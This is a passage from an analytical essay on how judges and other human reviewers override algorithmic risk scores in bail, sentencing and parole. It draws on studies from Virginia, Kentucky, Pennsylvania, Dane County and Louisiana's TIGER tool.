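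Reviewers can also narrow a racial gap. *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?* (Lee, Alvero and colleagues, 2026) describes a study by Cheng and colleagues of child welfare workers in Allegheny County, who decide which calls about children to investigate. The gap between investigation rates for Black and white children would have been 20% under the algorithm alone, and the workers reduced it to 9%. The paper also cites the opposite result from Kentucky, where judges disproportionately overrode recommendations in favour of harsher bail conditions for Black defendants.

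### What changes h and f

Some influences change which recommendations a reviewer overrides, while others change only how often she overrides. If her overrides make decisions worse, only the first kind can lead her to improve them.

Automation bias reduces both h and f. Green and Chen (2019), in *Disparate Interactions*, describe two forms of it. People may fail to notice the system's errors, or they may follow it without considering information that contradicts it. Algorithm aversion, the opposite tendency, makes people less forgiving of an algorithm's mistakes than of another person's. A judge who remembers one defendant the tool rated low-risk who went on to commit a robbery may start to override the tool in many kinds of cases, which raises both h and f.

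If the reviewer in the top row of the table trusted the tool less and doubled both her rates, she would fix 120 errors and make 160, so her net damage would grow from 20 errors to 40. If she trusted the tool more and halved both rates, it would shrink to 10. Her ratio would stay at three in both cases, so telling her to change how much she trusts the tool would change the size of the damage but would not make her overrides useful.

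To fix more errors relative to the number she makes, a judge needs facts that bear on the outcome and that the tool lacks. If she learns that a missed hearing on a defendant's record belongs to someone else with the same name, she can override that recommendation and leave the others alone. Irrelevant impressions don't help her in this way because they are unrelated to whether a recommendation is right. Suppose her mood adds five percentage points to both h, the share of wrong recommendations she overrides, and f, the share of correct ones she overrides. If the tool is wrong 20% of the time, then in 1,000 cases she fixes 10 more errors and makes 40 more.

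Good and bad reasons for overriding a tool are hard to tell apart because both come from things the judge notices and the tool does not. In *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023) studied bail judges in a large mid-Atlantic city and found that those who predicted badly gave too much weight to out-of-state addresses. These judges also detained more low-risk people after hearing a case in which a different defendant had been arrested for a serious violent offence while on release, which they may well have regarded as useful experience.

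Workload probably reduces h more than f. A judge has to read the file to find a false entry, and a judge with forty cases in a morning may not do that. Overriding a recommendation because of a bad impression takes very little time.

Fear of blame makes judges less willing to override a recommendation to detain than a recommendation to release. If a judge releases someone against a recommendation and that person commits a crime, everyone can see who ignored the warning. *Algorithmic Assistance with Recommendation-Dependent Preferences* treats the recommendation as a default that judges have an incentive to follow, even when it tells them nothing new. Some evidence from real courts supports this. In *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, Albright compared cases in which bail judges did and did not receive a recommendation, and found that lenient recommendations increased lenient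 decisions by 30–40% in marginal cases. Albright thinks the recommendations changed the consequences judges faced for certain decisions. A recommendation to release gives a judge some protection from blame, but by the same logic, judges are least likely to overturn a mistaken recommendation to detain.

A reviewer may have a goal other than prediction, as sentencing judges often do. If a judge gives probation to a 19-year-old with a high risk score because she thinks young people deserve less blame, and he reoffends, a researcher who measures only reoffending will count her override as an error. A formula works at sentencing only after people agree on what makes a sentence right, and they mostly have not agreed.

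### People and scores in the laboratory

Researchers can measure overrides most clearly in experiments, where they already know how each case turned out. In June 2018, Green and Chen asked 554 online workers to estimate the chance that real defendants would miss court or be arrested again before trial. Each participant saw 25 short profiles, and some also saw predictions from a tool the researchers had built to be about as accurate as the ones courts use.

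Each estimate scored 1 minus the squared gap between the estimate and the outcome. For example, an estimate of 30% risk for a defendant who stayed out of trouble scored 1 − 0.3² = 0.91.

| | Average score | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|
| People alone | 0.756 | 17.7% |
| People who saw the tool's prediction | 0.786 | 14.8% |
| Tool alone | 0.807 | 10.1% |

The tool helped people, but they would have done better to copy its predictions. Only 24% of those who saw the predictions performed better than the tool did. More confident participants tended to perform worse, and participants' opinions of the tool's accuracy were not significantly related to how accurate it had been on their cases.

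These scores are all modest. Someone who answered 50% every time would score 0.75, almost as much as the people working alone. About 30% of defendants in the data the cases came from missed court or were arrested again, so a participant who ignored the profiles and answered 30% every time would score about 0.79, probably matching the people who had the tool's help.

The participants also treated Black and white defendants differently. They went above the tool's estimate for 30% of Black defendants and 22% of white ones, and below it for 29% of Black defendants and 37% of white ones. Race did not significantly predict these departures once the researchers controlled for the defendants' other characteristics. Instead, participants raised their estimates for people with more arrests, convictions and missed hearings, which were more common among the Black defendants. The tool's estimates already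 reflected all of these, so the participants were counting them twice. A conscientious judge could easily do the same, since a long record looks like a good reason to be more careful than the score warrants.

A larger experiment in March 2019 covered lending as well as bail. Green and Chen, in *The Principles and Limits of Algorithm-in-the-Loop Decision Making*, had 1,156 people assess defendants and 732 assess loans from an online lender, with the tool's predictions presented in five ways. Nearly every version improved accuracy. But in nine of the ten combinations of task and presentation, people did not rely on the tool's predictions more when they were better, and in three of the bail versions people relied on them less when they were better. Explaining the predictions did not improve performance.

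Telling participants the outcome after each case made their estimates less accurate. In the bail task, it removed almost all the benefit of seeing the tool's predictions. This seems to be because outcomes are all-or-nothing. After learning whether the first defendant had got into trouble, many participants began to answer 0% or 100%. If a defendant's real risk is 40%, an estimate of 40% scores 0.76 on average, while an estimate of 0% scores 0.60. Judges also get all-or-nothing feedback, although much less of it.

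Seeing a score may also change how people weigh risk against other considerations, which Green and Chen (2020) examined in *Algorithmic Risk Assessments Can Alter Human Decision-Making Processes in High-Stakes Government Contexts*. *Unexpected Consequences of Algorithm-in-the-Loop Decision Making*, a NeurIPS conference abstract on this line of work, reports that participants who saw scores became more averse to risk. A tool could therefore make a judge's predictions more accurate but also make her decisions harsher.

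Grgić-Hlača, Engel and Gummadi (2019), in *Human Decision Making with Machine Assistance*, asked a simpler yes-or-no question, so the formula applies. They showed 50 defendants from the Broward County data to 103 people, most of whom had served on a jury. The participants predicted whether each defendant would reoffend, saw the prediction of a tool that was 68% accurate, and answered again. Their accuracy rose from 60.2% to 61.6%, and they changed only 7.6% of their answers.

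After seeing the advice, participants disagreed with the tool in about 23 of every 100 cases. The totals imply that about 8 of those disagreements were right and between 14 and 15 were wrong. Participants therefore overrode about 25% of the tool's wrong predictions (h) and about 21% of its correct ones (f), which means they could hardly tell the two apart. The ratio of h to f was 1.2, but it must exceed 2.1 for overrides to improve the accuracy of a tool that is wrong 32% of the time.

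Before participants saw the advice, they disagreed with the tool's prediction in 28 of every 100 cases. By the same calculation, they were right in about 10 of those. After seeing the advice, they gave up roughly two correct disagreements and three or four incorrect ones. In a follow-up with a small group, telling participants the true outcome after every case did not make them any more likely to follow the advice.

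Professionals may do better. For *Falling Asleep at the Wheel*, Dell'Acqua hired 181 recruiters to review 44 CVs each and judge whether the candidates were good enough at maths to interview. He scored their judgements against the candidates' real test results. Some recruiters had a tool that was right 85% of the time, others had one that was right 75% of the time, and all of them knew how accurate their tool was.

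| | No tool | 75% tool | 85% tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recruiters' correct decisions | 72% | 75% | 74% |
| How often they followed the tool | – | 53% | 74% |
| Time per CV | 20 seconds | 30 seconds | 19 seconds |

People with the better tool made slightly fewer correct decisions than people with the weaker one, but the difference could easily be chance. The difference was larger on a ten-point scale that also took confidence into account, but was still only borderline statistically significant. Dell'Acqua concludes that a good tool makes people stop paying attention.

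The figures for time support this, but inattention alone cannot explain the poor results. Recruiters who accepted every recommendation would have been right 85% of the time. The recruiters in the study were right 74% of the time, so they must have overturned at least 10 or 11 good recommendations in every 100. Their problem was overriding the tool about a quarter of the time without looking closely enough to do so well, rather than following it too much.

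Across these experiments, people with a tool tended to do worse than the tool alone, but the experiments leave out much of what happens in court. *The Impact of Algorithmic Risk Assessments on Human Predictions* (2021) notes that online workers do not represent experts, and that they only make predictions while experts make decisions. An equally important limitation is that the short profiles usually contained little or nothing that the tool had not already used, so participants had few opportunities to make a good override. A judge who can read the whole file might have a much higher h.

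Later research in real workplaces gives this some support. Lee and colleagues cite a study by De-Arteaga and colleagues, which found that child welfare hotline staff were less likely to follow a score when it was wrong, even though overriding it could require a supervisor's approval. But they also cite Sele and Chugunova, who found that people monitoring an algorithm were less likely to intervene when its recommendations were least accurate.

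Their own experiment covered 19,545 applications to a selective American university. They built two models of similar accuracy that gave different scores to over 70% of applicants, and randomly chose which score the admissions officers would see. A more favourable score made no meaningful difference to an applicant's chance of admission. This is reassuring for applicants with unluckily low scores, but it may also mean that officers learn little from the scores when they are right.

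### Overrides that nobody can grade

Outside the laboratory, a court rarely has the numbers to calculate h and f. Selective labels are the obstacle, as they were for the auditor of the refused car loan.

| Recommendation | Reviewer's override | What anyone can observe afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Detain | Release | Whether the defendant missed court or was arrested again |
| Release | Detain | Nothing about what the defendant would have done |
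| Refuse the loan | Approve | Whether the borrower repaid |
| Approve the loan | Refuse | Nothing about whether the applicant would have repaid |

When a judge detains someone whom a tool would release, the override can never be proved wrong, because no one can observe what that person would have done if released. Lenient overrides have observable outcomes, but these are easy to misread. Suppose a judge releases 40 of the 100 people whom a tool would detain, and 30 of them cause no trouble. She has fixed 30 errors and made 10, but this doesn't show good judgment if 75 of the 100 would have caused no trouble, because releasing 40 at random would give the same result on average. Knowing whether she chose well would require knowing what the other 60 would have done if released, which no one can observe because they were jailed.

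We can't observe how detained defendants would have behaved if released, and assumptions about it do little to settle how many judges did worse than the algorithm. Angelova and colleagues assumed first that every detained defendant would have behaved well, and then that every one would have missed court or been arrested again. Between these extremes, the share of judges who did worse than the algorithm could be anything from 0% to 98%.

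The laboratory studies of bail avoided the problem by using people whose later conduct was on record. Green and Chen used only defendants whom a judge had released, so their results provide little evidence about people whom judges considered too dangerous to release.

### Judges with similar caseloads

Some courts assign cases to judges by rota. This is close to random, so each judge gets a similar mix of defendants. Researchers can therefore use a lenient judge's cases to estimate what would have happened in a strict judge's cases had that judge been more lenient.

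Suppose two judges each receive 1,000 similar defendants. Judge Adams releases all of them, and 200 miss court or are rearrested. Judge Brown releases 800, and 120 of them miss court or are rearrested. Because the caseloads are alike, about 200 of Brown's defendants would have missed court or been rearrested if he had released everyone. So about 80 of the 200 people he detained would have done so, and he detained the other 120 or so needlessly.

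Adams's cases also provide a test of the tool. She released all 800 of her lowest-scoring defendants, so their outcomes are known. Suppose 100 of them got into trouble. A court that released as many people as Brown but chose them by score alone would have had 100 failures instead of 120, and would have detained 100 people needlessly instead of 120. Brown makes 240 errors and the score alone makes 200, so his departures from it do more harm than good.

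Brown and the tool should be compared at the same release rate. A judge who releases more people than the tool recommends will see more failures even if her predictions are excellent, because she has chosen to accept more risk. Holding the number of releases constant removes that difference in values, so the comparison measures only who is better at choosing whom to release.

No judge releases everyone, so researchers have to estimate what would happen if one did. They plot each judge's release rate against the share of released defendants who got into trouble, draw a line through the points and extend it to a release rate of 100%. Angelova and colleagues did this with 37,855 cases and 62 judges, repeating it for defendants below various risk scores. Judges already release most people with low scores, so the line does not have to extend far. By this method, about 90% of the judges did worse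 than the algorithm when they overrode it, and the other 10% did better.

The method depends on the judges' caseloads being alike, so it would fail in a court that sent the most serious cases to its most experienced judge. It also requires a single, measurable goal, so it suits bail better than sentencing. The results describe judges in general, since most of the estimates for individual judges were too imprecise to show reliably how well each had done. No estimate of this kind can establish whether a particular override was right.

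Researchers can instead choose at random which cases come with a score. *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (2024) analyses a trial of this kind with the Public Safety Assessment. When judges disagreed with the tool's recommendations, the recommendations tended to be harsher. A trial like this can show whether giving judges a score changes their decisions, but it is harder to tell whether they were right to depart from it. The tool never decided cases alone, and when a judge set cash bail, nobody could observe what the defendant would have done if released on a signature.

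## How judges use risk scores in sentencing and bail

A sentencing judge must weigh what the crime deserves as well as the risk that the offender will commit another, so she may set a risk score aside even when she thinks it is accurate. Some of the best evidence on how often judges do this comes from Virginia, where the state's sentencing commission records every felony sentence.

### Virginia's recommendations for diversion

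Virginia began using its risk assessment tool for nonviolent offenders statewide in July 2002. Stevenson and Doleac (2019) studied what followed in *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans*. The tool covers people convicted of drug offences, larceny or fraud who have no violent convictions and for whom the ordinary sentencing guidelines recommend jail or prison. If they score below the cut-off, it recommends diversion, such as probation or, for people facing prison, a shorter term in a local jail.

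A prosecutor or probation officer fills in the worksheets. The cover page shows the judge the usual sentencing range and, just under it, a box labelled "Recommended for Alternative Punishment". The score is on a later page, given only as a number of points, with no estimate of how likely the offender is to commit another crime.

Someone who scores one point below the cut-off is hardly safer than someone one point above it, so a sharp difference between their sentences must come from the ticked box recommending diversion. Stevenson and Doleac found that people just below the cut-off were 6 percentage points less likely to go to jail or prison and received sentences about 23% shorter. But judges diverted fewer than half of the people the tool recommended for diversion. In an earlier brief, Stevenson and Doleac (2018) reported that the median judge diverted about 40% of them, the strictest judges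 around 20% and the most lenient almost 70%.

Nearly nine in ten felony convictions in Virginia came from guilty pleas, often with a sentence that the two sides had already agreed on and the judge only had to approve. Prosecutors could see the risk score during those negotiations, so some of the overrides attributed to judges were prosecutors' decisions.

To measure the tool's overall effect, Stevenson and Doleac compared the change in sentences for offenders it covered with the change over the same years for offenders it did not cover. A new budget or a rise in crime would affect both groups, so any difference between the two changes probably comes from the tool. They found almost no difference. Stevenson and Doleac (2023) estimate in the *Online Appendix* to the published study that the tool raised the share of offenders who went to jail or prison by 1 percentage point, from 79%. The share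 convicted of a new felony within three years rose by 0.8 points, from 19%. Neither change is statistically distinguishable from zero.

Judges had become more lenient with low-risk offenders and harsher with high-risk ones. The two shifts cancelled out, so the tool did not free prison beds as the legislature had wanted. Crime should still have fallen, since the people in custody were now riskier on average, but Stevenson and Doleac found no robust evidence that it did. Judges also seemed to use the tool less over time.

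### Who received leniency

The overrides followed a pattern. The table shows how sentences differed between people with the same risk score, guidelines recommendation and judge.

| Group | Sentence compared with others who had the same score |
|---|---|
| Under 23 | 23% shorter |
| Women | 12% shorter |
| Married people | 7% shorter |
| Unemployed people | 7% shorter |
| Black people | 12% longer |

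The leniency for young people looks deliberate. The gap in sentences between younger and older people with the same risk score was almost as large after Stevenson and Doleac accounted for the guidelines recommendation, which already reflects a person's record. This matters because being young adds points, so an older person with the same score probably has a longer record, which usually means a longer sentence. Courts have long treated youth as a reason for less blame, and judges seem to have kept doing so even though the tool scored young people as higher risk.

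Nobody offers a similar defence of the racial gap. The gap was still about 12% when Stevenson and Doleac also accounted for a second score, which used race as a predictor of reconviction. They built it to test whether judges were correcting for an original score that understated the risk Black offenders posed.

Judges sentenced Black offenders more harshly even before they had the tool. Stevenson and Doleac found no evidence that this gap changed across the state, though their data cannot rule out a moderate increase. The gap grew in the courts where the tool had the most influence. Black offenders there had higher scores, and judges were more likely to be lenient despite a high score when the offender was white.

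### Why crime did not fall, and what obedience would have changed

Age is one of the best predictors of crime, so judges who are reluctant to lock up young people give up much of any risk score's value for preventing crime.

The tool also predicted poorly. Its AUC was 0.579, not far above the 0.5 that random scores would get. Stevenson and Doleac built a machine-learning model with many more inputs, including race, and its AUC was only 0.591. The tool's poor accuracy therefore has less to do with its design than with the difficulty of the task. Everyone it scores has been convicted of a nonviolent felony and has no violent record, so there are few pairs of people whose risks are easy to tell apart.

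There was no evidence in the comparison around the cut-off that prison had made the high-risk group more likely to reoffend, which would have offset the benefit of locking them up. People who went to jail or prison had fewer new convictions for up to seven years after sentencing.

In the final version of their study, Stevenson and Doleac (2024) conclude that if judges had strictly followed the recommendations, incarceration would have fallen but sentences for young people would have increased. The size of the reduction depends on what diversion means. The share of offenders in custody would have dropped by about 19 percentage points if every low-risk offender had gone free, but only by about 7 if those facing prison had spent a year in jail instead. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi add that the simulation implies slightly more reoffending. This estimate assumes that jailed people would have behaved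 like released people with the same score.

The simulated change was much worse for offenders under 23. If judges had strictly followed the score, these offenders' chance of incarceration would have risen by 15 percentage points relative to older offenders and their sentences by 53%. With judges free to override the score, the increases were 4 points and 12%. Whether the judges frustrated a reform or softened it depends on how one weighs sending more young people to prison against sending fewer people there overall, which can't be determined from the score.

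Virginia's risk tool for sex offenders can only raise the top of the recommended sentencing range, yet sentences for rape became shorter on average after courts adopted it. Stevenson and Doleac suspect that low scores protected judges politically when they gave lighter sentences. Several judges told them in interviews that a judge suffers far more for releasing someone who reoffends than for needlessly imprisoning someone harmless. The number of cases was small and this explanation is a guess, but later evidence from Kentucky bail courts gave it some support.

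### Pennsylvania's "non-thing"

Most judges in Pennsylvania, unlike those in Virginia, seem to have ignored their state's risk assessment tool. Pennsylvania introduced it in July 2020, after a decade of work to satisfy a 2010 law. For *Ghosting the Machine*, Pruss (2023) interviewed 15 criminal court judges in five counties, along with probation officers and staff of the state's sentencing commission. The judges called the tool "useless", "boring" and "a non-thing". The commission's own early analysis also found that the tool had no effect on sentencing.

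The tool adds up points for age, gender, past convictions and the current offence to give a score from 0 to 18. An offender under 21 gets five points for age. The tool does not recommend a sentence. If the score is low or high, it recommends that the judge seek more information, usually by ordering a presentence report. The commission hoped these reports would help judges identify people suited to punishments other than prison.

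Even judges who strongly supported risk assessment had no use for this tool, so Pruss rejects a common explanation among psychologists, that such neglect comes from distrust of algorithms. Pruss instead points to three features of the organisation around the tool.

Local custom was one factor. Counties differ widely in how often their judges order presentence reports and in what the reports contain. Judges who already order a report for nearly everyone learn nothing from a recommendation to order one. In counties that rarely use the reports, judges who followed the recommendation would be adding to the work of overworked probation departments that seldom produce them and received no extra money from the state.

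The commission had also removed much of the information a judge might have used. Between 2017 and 2019 it received more than 100 public testimonies, most of them hostile, and responded by dropping the most controversial parts one at a time. An early version showed the judge an offender's score and how it compared with other people's. The final version shows a small box containing either "Additional Information" or "NA". "Additional Information" appears for both low-risk and high-risk offenders, so the judge cannot tell from the label which kind an offender is.

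Finally, the commission did a poor job of getting information about the tool to judges.

Only 17% of the judges Pruss approached agreed to be interviewed. Pruss thinks those who did were probably more familiar with risk tools than their colleagues, which makes their indifference more telling. The commission developed the tool in public and listened to objections, so the reform was fairly transparent. That openness did not settle the critics' main worry, that the tool would repeat the racial bias in criminal records, and judges ended up with a recommendation that was hardly worth reading. Pruss also warns that waiting for extra reports may keep some defendants in jail longer.

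### The case for algorithms at bail

Bail decisions offer stronger evidence because judges are supposed to consider only whether a defendant will return to court and avoid committing new crimes. This gives researchers a clearer standard for calling a decision a mistake.

Much of the optimism about algorithms in this setting goes back to a simulation that Jon Kleinberg, Himabindu Lakkaraju and three co-authors published in 2018. They trained a machine-learning model on past bail cases from New York City and calculated what would have happened if it had chosen whom to release. According to Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, the model could have cut crime, which here mostly meant failure to appear in court, by up to 24.7% without detaining more people, or cut detention by up to 41.9% without increasing crime. Racial disparities would also have shrunk.

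The simulation also showed that judges released defendants with a 75% risk almost as often as those with a 48% risk. They were too lenient with high-risk defendants facing minor charges and too harsh with low-risk defendants facing serious ones. The additional defendants detained by stricter judges came from all risk levels, instead of the riskiest being detained first. Even a model trained to imitate the judges made better decisions than they did, perhaps because it applied their usual policy more consistently.

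There are reasons to discount these numbers. The model replaced the judges in the simulation, but in real courts judges still make the decisions. Stevenson and Doleac argue that bail judges, too, may be lenient with young people on purpose, in which case researchers have mistaken some leniency for bad prediction. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi also describe a study by Ashesh Rambachan, who used the same data but made weaker assumptions about what judges want. He estimated that at least 20% of them make systematic mistakes about risk. Replacing judges with a model improved outcomes in the kinds of case where those mistakes occurred, but whether replacing them in every case did so depended on how one weighed crime against detention.

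### A randomised trial in Dane County

Courts in Dane County, Wisconsin, ran the first randomised trial of a risk tool in real hearings. Griffin, Danser and colleagues (2024) summarise the final results in *Randomized Control Trial Evaluation of the Implementation of the PSA-DMF*. The trial used the Public Safety Assessment in a random half of first bail hearings from mid-2017 until the end of 2019. In those hearings, the judge (a judicial officer called a commissioner) and the lawyers on both sides saw scores for missing court and for a new arrest, a flag for violence, and a recommendation that combined the scores with local policy. In the other half, they saw none of this.

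*Does AI help humans make better decisions?* analyses interim data from 1,891 of these cases. It sorts decisions into signature bonds, which let defendants go home on a promise to return, and cash bail, which requires a deposit first. The researchers could calculate the tool's recommendation in every case, so they could also count how often judges' decisions matched it when the judges had not seen it.

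| | Judge did not see the recommendation | Judge saw it |
|---|---|---|
| Tool and judge both chose a signature bond | 510 | 543 |
| Tool chose a signature bond, judge set cash bail | 89 | 70 |
| Tool and judge both chose cash bail | 149 | 173 |
| Tool chose cash bail, judge gave a signature bond | 195 | 162 |
| Agreement | 69.9% | 75.5% |

Dyevre and Shahvaroughi write that judges with the tool followed it 70% of the time. These counts give 75.5%, and 70% is how often judges agreed with the tool by coincidence. The recommendation therefore raised agreement by fewer than 6 cases per 100.

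Judges overrode 11% of recommendations for a signature bond and 48% of recommendations for cash bail. Judges who worried only about blame would do the opposite, since releasing someone against advice is riskier for their career. These judges evidently thought the tool was too harsh and were willing to act on that view.

The researchers used random assignment to get around selective labels and test whether the tool reduced errors. Random assignment makes the two groups alike, so about the same number of people in each would have behaved well on a signature bond. Suppose each group has 1,000 people. Judges with the tool give signature bonds to 700, of whom 550 behave well and 150 do not. Judges without it give them to 680, of whom 535 behave well and 145 do not. The judges with the tool released 15 more people who behaved well, so they must have set needless cash bail for 15 fewer. They also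 released 5 more who did not behave well. Overall, they made 10 fewer errors, and the researchers can calculate this difference without knowing how many errors either group made in total.

In the real data, showing judges the recommendation made almost no difference to their error rate, and the change was not significant whether the researchers counted missed hearings, new arrests or new arrests for violence.

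The tool alone did worse than the judges. It never decided a case in the trial, but most of the comparison is still possible. When the tool recommended cash bail and the judge set a signature bond, the researchers could see how the defendant behaved. The result of following the tool was unknown only in the 159 cases where the judge was harsher, so the researchers could calculate a best and worst case for the tool. Its recommendations produced more false positives, meaning cash bail for people who would have caused no trouble. A large language model tested in 2024 also did worse than the judges, though such models have improved considerably since then.

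This result depends on how one weighs the two kinds of error. *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (2020), an earlier analysis of the same trial, suggests that the recommendations are too severe unless a county considers missed hearings and new crimes very harmful. It also found hints that the tool made judges more lenient with women at every level of risk and stricter with men it rated risky.

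The final report confirms that judges moved somewhat toward the tool's recommendations. Among defendants who scored 5 out of 6 for risk of a new arrest, 45% received a signature bond when the judge had the tool, compared with 58% when the judge did not. Most of the others had to pay $500 or less. But the tool did not significantly change rearrests (28% with the tool, 27% without), missed hearings, days in jail or measures of racial fairness.

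Griffin and colleagues offer two tentative explanations. First, the tool did not distinguish well between high-risk and low-risk defendants in Dane County, where those with high scores for missing court missed it only slightly more often than those with low scores. Second, the type of bail may have made little difference. They estimate that it would change the behavior of only about 5% of the people arrested. If so, even a perfect forecast could have prevented little crime, because most defendants likely to miss court would still miss it if a judge set cash bail.

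### The judges who beat the algorithm

Angelova and colleagues found that about 90% of the judges they studied in a mid-Atlantic city did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it, which seems to contradict the Wisconsin trial. On average, overrides raised the rate of missed hearings and new arrests by 2.4 percentage points, or about 15%. Nearly 70% of the judges would have done better by choosing their overrides at random.

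Part of the difference comes from what the two studies measure. In Dane County, the tool recommended cash bail in 36% of cases and judges set it in about 25%, so some of the tool's extra false positives came from its stricter cut-off. Angelova and colleagues removed that effect by holding the release rate constant. A tool can rank defendants by risk better than most judges do and still recommend too much detention. The studies also covered different tools and cities, and the Dane County tool may have been worse at prediction.

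For the 10% of judges who outperformed the algorithm, overrides made decisions both more accurate and fairer. These judges were not especially lenient or strict. They were similar to their colleagues in age, other demographics, politics and years of experience, but far fewer had worked in law enforcement. They overrode the algorithm about as often as the others did, and for defendants with similar recorded characteristics.

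The better judges differed from the weaker ones in how they used information that the algorithm lacked. Angelova and colleagues trained a new model to predict each group's decisions from the recorded facts alone. The better judges were more accurate than the model that predicted their decisions, so the other information they used was helping them. The weaker judges were less accurate than the model, so they would have done better to weigh the recorded facts as they usually did and ignore everything else they noticed in the courtroom.

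In a survey about what matters when setting money bail, the weaker judges said they gave far more weight to demographic factors such as race, while the better judges gave more to mental health, drug use and whether the defendant could afford to pay. The better judges also set money bail less often and were more likely to require treatment or counselling. The weaker judges paid too little attention to aggravating circumstances, which predict trouble.

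The study covered only 62 judges, so the top 10% is about six people, and a survey cannot establish that asking about drug use makes a judge accurate. But the study shows that overrides can help, which the laboratory experiments mostly failed to show. It also suggests that a single rule for all judges, such as "follow the score" or "use your discretion", will suit only some of them.

### Kentucky and the protection of a recommendation

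Kentucky's bail judges already had risk scores before June 2011, when a new law added a recommendation not to set money bail for low-risk and moderate-risk defendants. The scores stayed the same, so the change offered an unusual chance to separate the effect of a recommendation from the effect of a score.

Albright found that decisions without money bail rose by about 50% for these defendants. The law also required judges to consider the scores, which some had been ignoring, so part of the rise could have come from new information. Albright estimated that judges had already used the scores in about 80% of cases, and so attributed an increase of 30–40% near the cut-off to the recommendation itself. Albright then looked at people charged with misdemeanours who had no risk factors. Judges could already see this without the score, yet lenient decisions rose by about 15 percentage points even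 for this group.

The results fit Albright's explanation that a recommendation to release shields the judge from blame. They also fit a simpler explanation, that judges followed the recommendation because the legislature had declared release without money bail the normal outcome. In either case, the recommendation changed decisions more than the score did.

The reform changed judges' decisions much less than the legislature had hoped. According to Stevenson and Doleac, the share of low-risk and moderate-risk defendants released before trial rose by 4 percentage points, from 63% to 67%. It would have risen by 37 points if judges had always followed the recommendation. Within a couple of years, the rate was lower than before the reform. The median judge still overrode the recommendation about two-thirds of the time, and some judges almost never released anyone without money bail. These figures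 are compatible with Albright's, because a large percentage increase in release without money bail, from a low starting point, still leaves most defendants with money bail. Many of the defendants who were now released without it would probably have paid bail and been released anyway.

Pruss describes research on the same reform which found that judges overrode recommendations for leniency more often for Black defendants than for similar white defendants. As a result, a policy meant to reduce the use of money bail widened the racial gap in release. The similar defendants had the same scores and recommendations, so the difference arose entirely from the judges' review, and an audit of the tool alone would have missed it.

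### Rubber-stamping and arbitrary discretion

Critics of human oversight have two opposite fears. Judges may approve whatever the computer proposes, or they may override it for no good reason.

The 2026 review by Dyevre and Shahvaroughi concludes that risk tools have had at most modest effects on bail and sentencing decisions and that the evidence does not suggest judges rely on them too much. The finding of modest effects seems right for the tools researchers have tested, but rigorous research covers only a few tools, nearly all of them in the United States. The review also cites a pooled analysis of 22 studies in which places with risk tools had less incarceration and less reoffending, but more than half of those studies had a serious risk of bias.

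The finding about reliance needs a qualification, because an override rate alone doesn't show how carefully judges review recommendations. A judge who overrides 30% of them might still accept the other 70% without reading the file. The Dane County figures are better evidence because they show that most of the agreement between judges and the tool would have occurred without it. Judges there agreed with the tool three times out of four, which alone could easily have suggested that they were accepting its recommendations automatically.

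Judges sometimes follow a recommendation that is plainly wrong. Albright cites a 2012 study of sentencing guidelines by Bushway, Owens and Piehl, in which calculation errors had made some recommendations too high and others too low. The errors affected the sentences judges imposed. Judges may therefore be more likely to rubber-stamp an official sentencing range, which they are used to treating as the normal answer, than a new score they distrust.

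The fear of arbitrary discretion has more evidence behind it, including the coin-toss overrides in the mid-Atlantic city and disagreement among judges. In *Do Judges Behave Like Algorithms?*, Manchanda, Chen and colleagues (2026) studied 22,361 bail decisions by 21 magistrates in Harris County, Texas, which includes Houston. When they matched similar cases, the same magistrate treated them alike 76% of the time, but two different magistrates reached the same result only about 55% of the time. Magistrates refused release on a personal bond in more than 80% of all cases, so the matched cases were presumably closer calls than most, and agreement across all cases should be higher.

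Each magistrate was fairly predictable. A short set of rules, based on facts such as age, pending cases and earlier warrants, reproduced at least 85% of decisions for 17 of the 21 magistrates, once the researchers set aside cases that no simple rule could explain. Those exceptions made up 2% to 33% of a magistrate's cases. The researchers read the files for a sample of them and found an explanation for every one. Some contained a data error, some involved charges in another county, and in others the magistrate had mentioned a detail missing from the database.

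The individual magistrates were therefore less arbitrary than the system that assigned cases to them. The researchers' models predicted that two of the magistrates would disagree in 94% of cases involving people aged 24 or younger. Giving both the same risk score would bring their decisions closer only if they gave it similar weight, and judges in Virginia and Kentucky differed in how much weight they gave to risk scores.

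## Parole boards with and without discretion

A parole board can see what a prisoner has done in the ten years since sentencing, which the judge could only guess at, so it ought to be better placed to notice that a risk score is out of date. But in 2024 Louisiana barred nearly all prisoners whose scores were not low from appearing before its board.

### A tool for choosing treatment

Louisiana's tool is called TIGER (Targeted Interventions to Greater Enhance Re-entry). The state corrections department and researchers at Louisiana State University (LSU) built it with a $1.75 million grant under a 2014 federal programme to help states reduce their prison populations. ProPublica investigated the tool with the local outlet Verite News. Keith Nordyke, a lawyer who helped create TIGER, told ProPublica that the purpose was to give the highest-risk prisoners counselling, therapy and job training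 before they went home.

Most of the inputs describe a prisoner's past, including his crimes, work history, age at first arrest, and any marijuana convictions or earlier parole revocations. Nothing he does in prison to rehabilitate himself counts. This omission matters a great deal for judging whether a drug treatment course worked, though it hardly matters when staff are choosing who should take one.

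LSU's *Justice Reinvestment* (2021), an article promoting TIGER, gives the tool's accuracy as at least 80%, based on what happened to more than 100,000 people released over 15 years. The 13-question tool it replaced was 62% accurate. About 42% of released prisoners were returning within five years, so predicting that nobody would return would have been right about 58% of the time. If the 80% refers to the same outcome, TIGER is unusually accurate. But the figure comes from TIGER's developers, and the article does not explain how they decided whether a risk level counted as a right or wrong prediction.

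The board began using the scores in 2018, as one factor among several. The tool's makers had welcomed its use in parole decisions when it helped people get out, although Nordyke's account makes any use against prisoners sound like a betrayal of its purpose. Law students at LSU cited favourable scores when arguing for prisoners' release. Andrew Hundley, who had received life without parole at 15, won release in 2016 partly because of a low TIGER score that the developers calculated specially for his hearing.

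Board members differed over how much weight to give the score. Some refused to parole anyone with a moderate or high rating. Tony Marabella, a former judge on the board, told ProPublica that he cared more about what a moderate-risk prisoner had accomplished. The 2024 law ended that disagreement by making a low score a condition of eligibility.

### Two drug offenders with the same score

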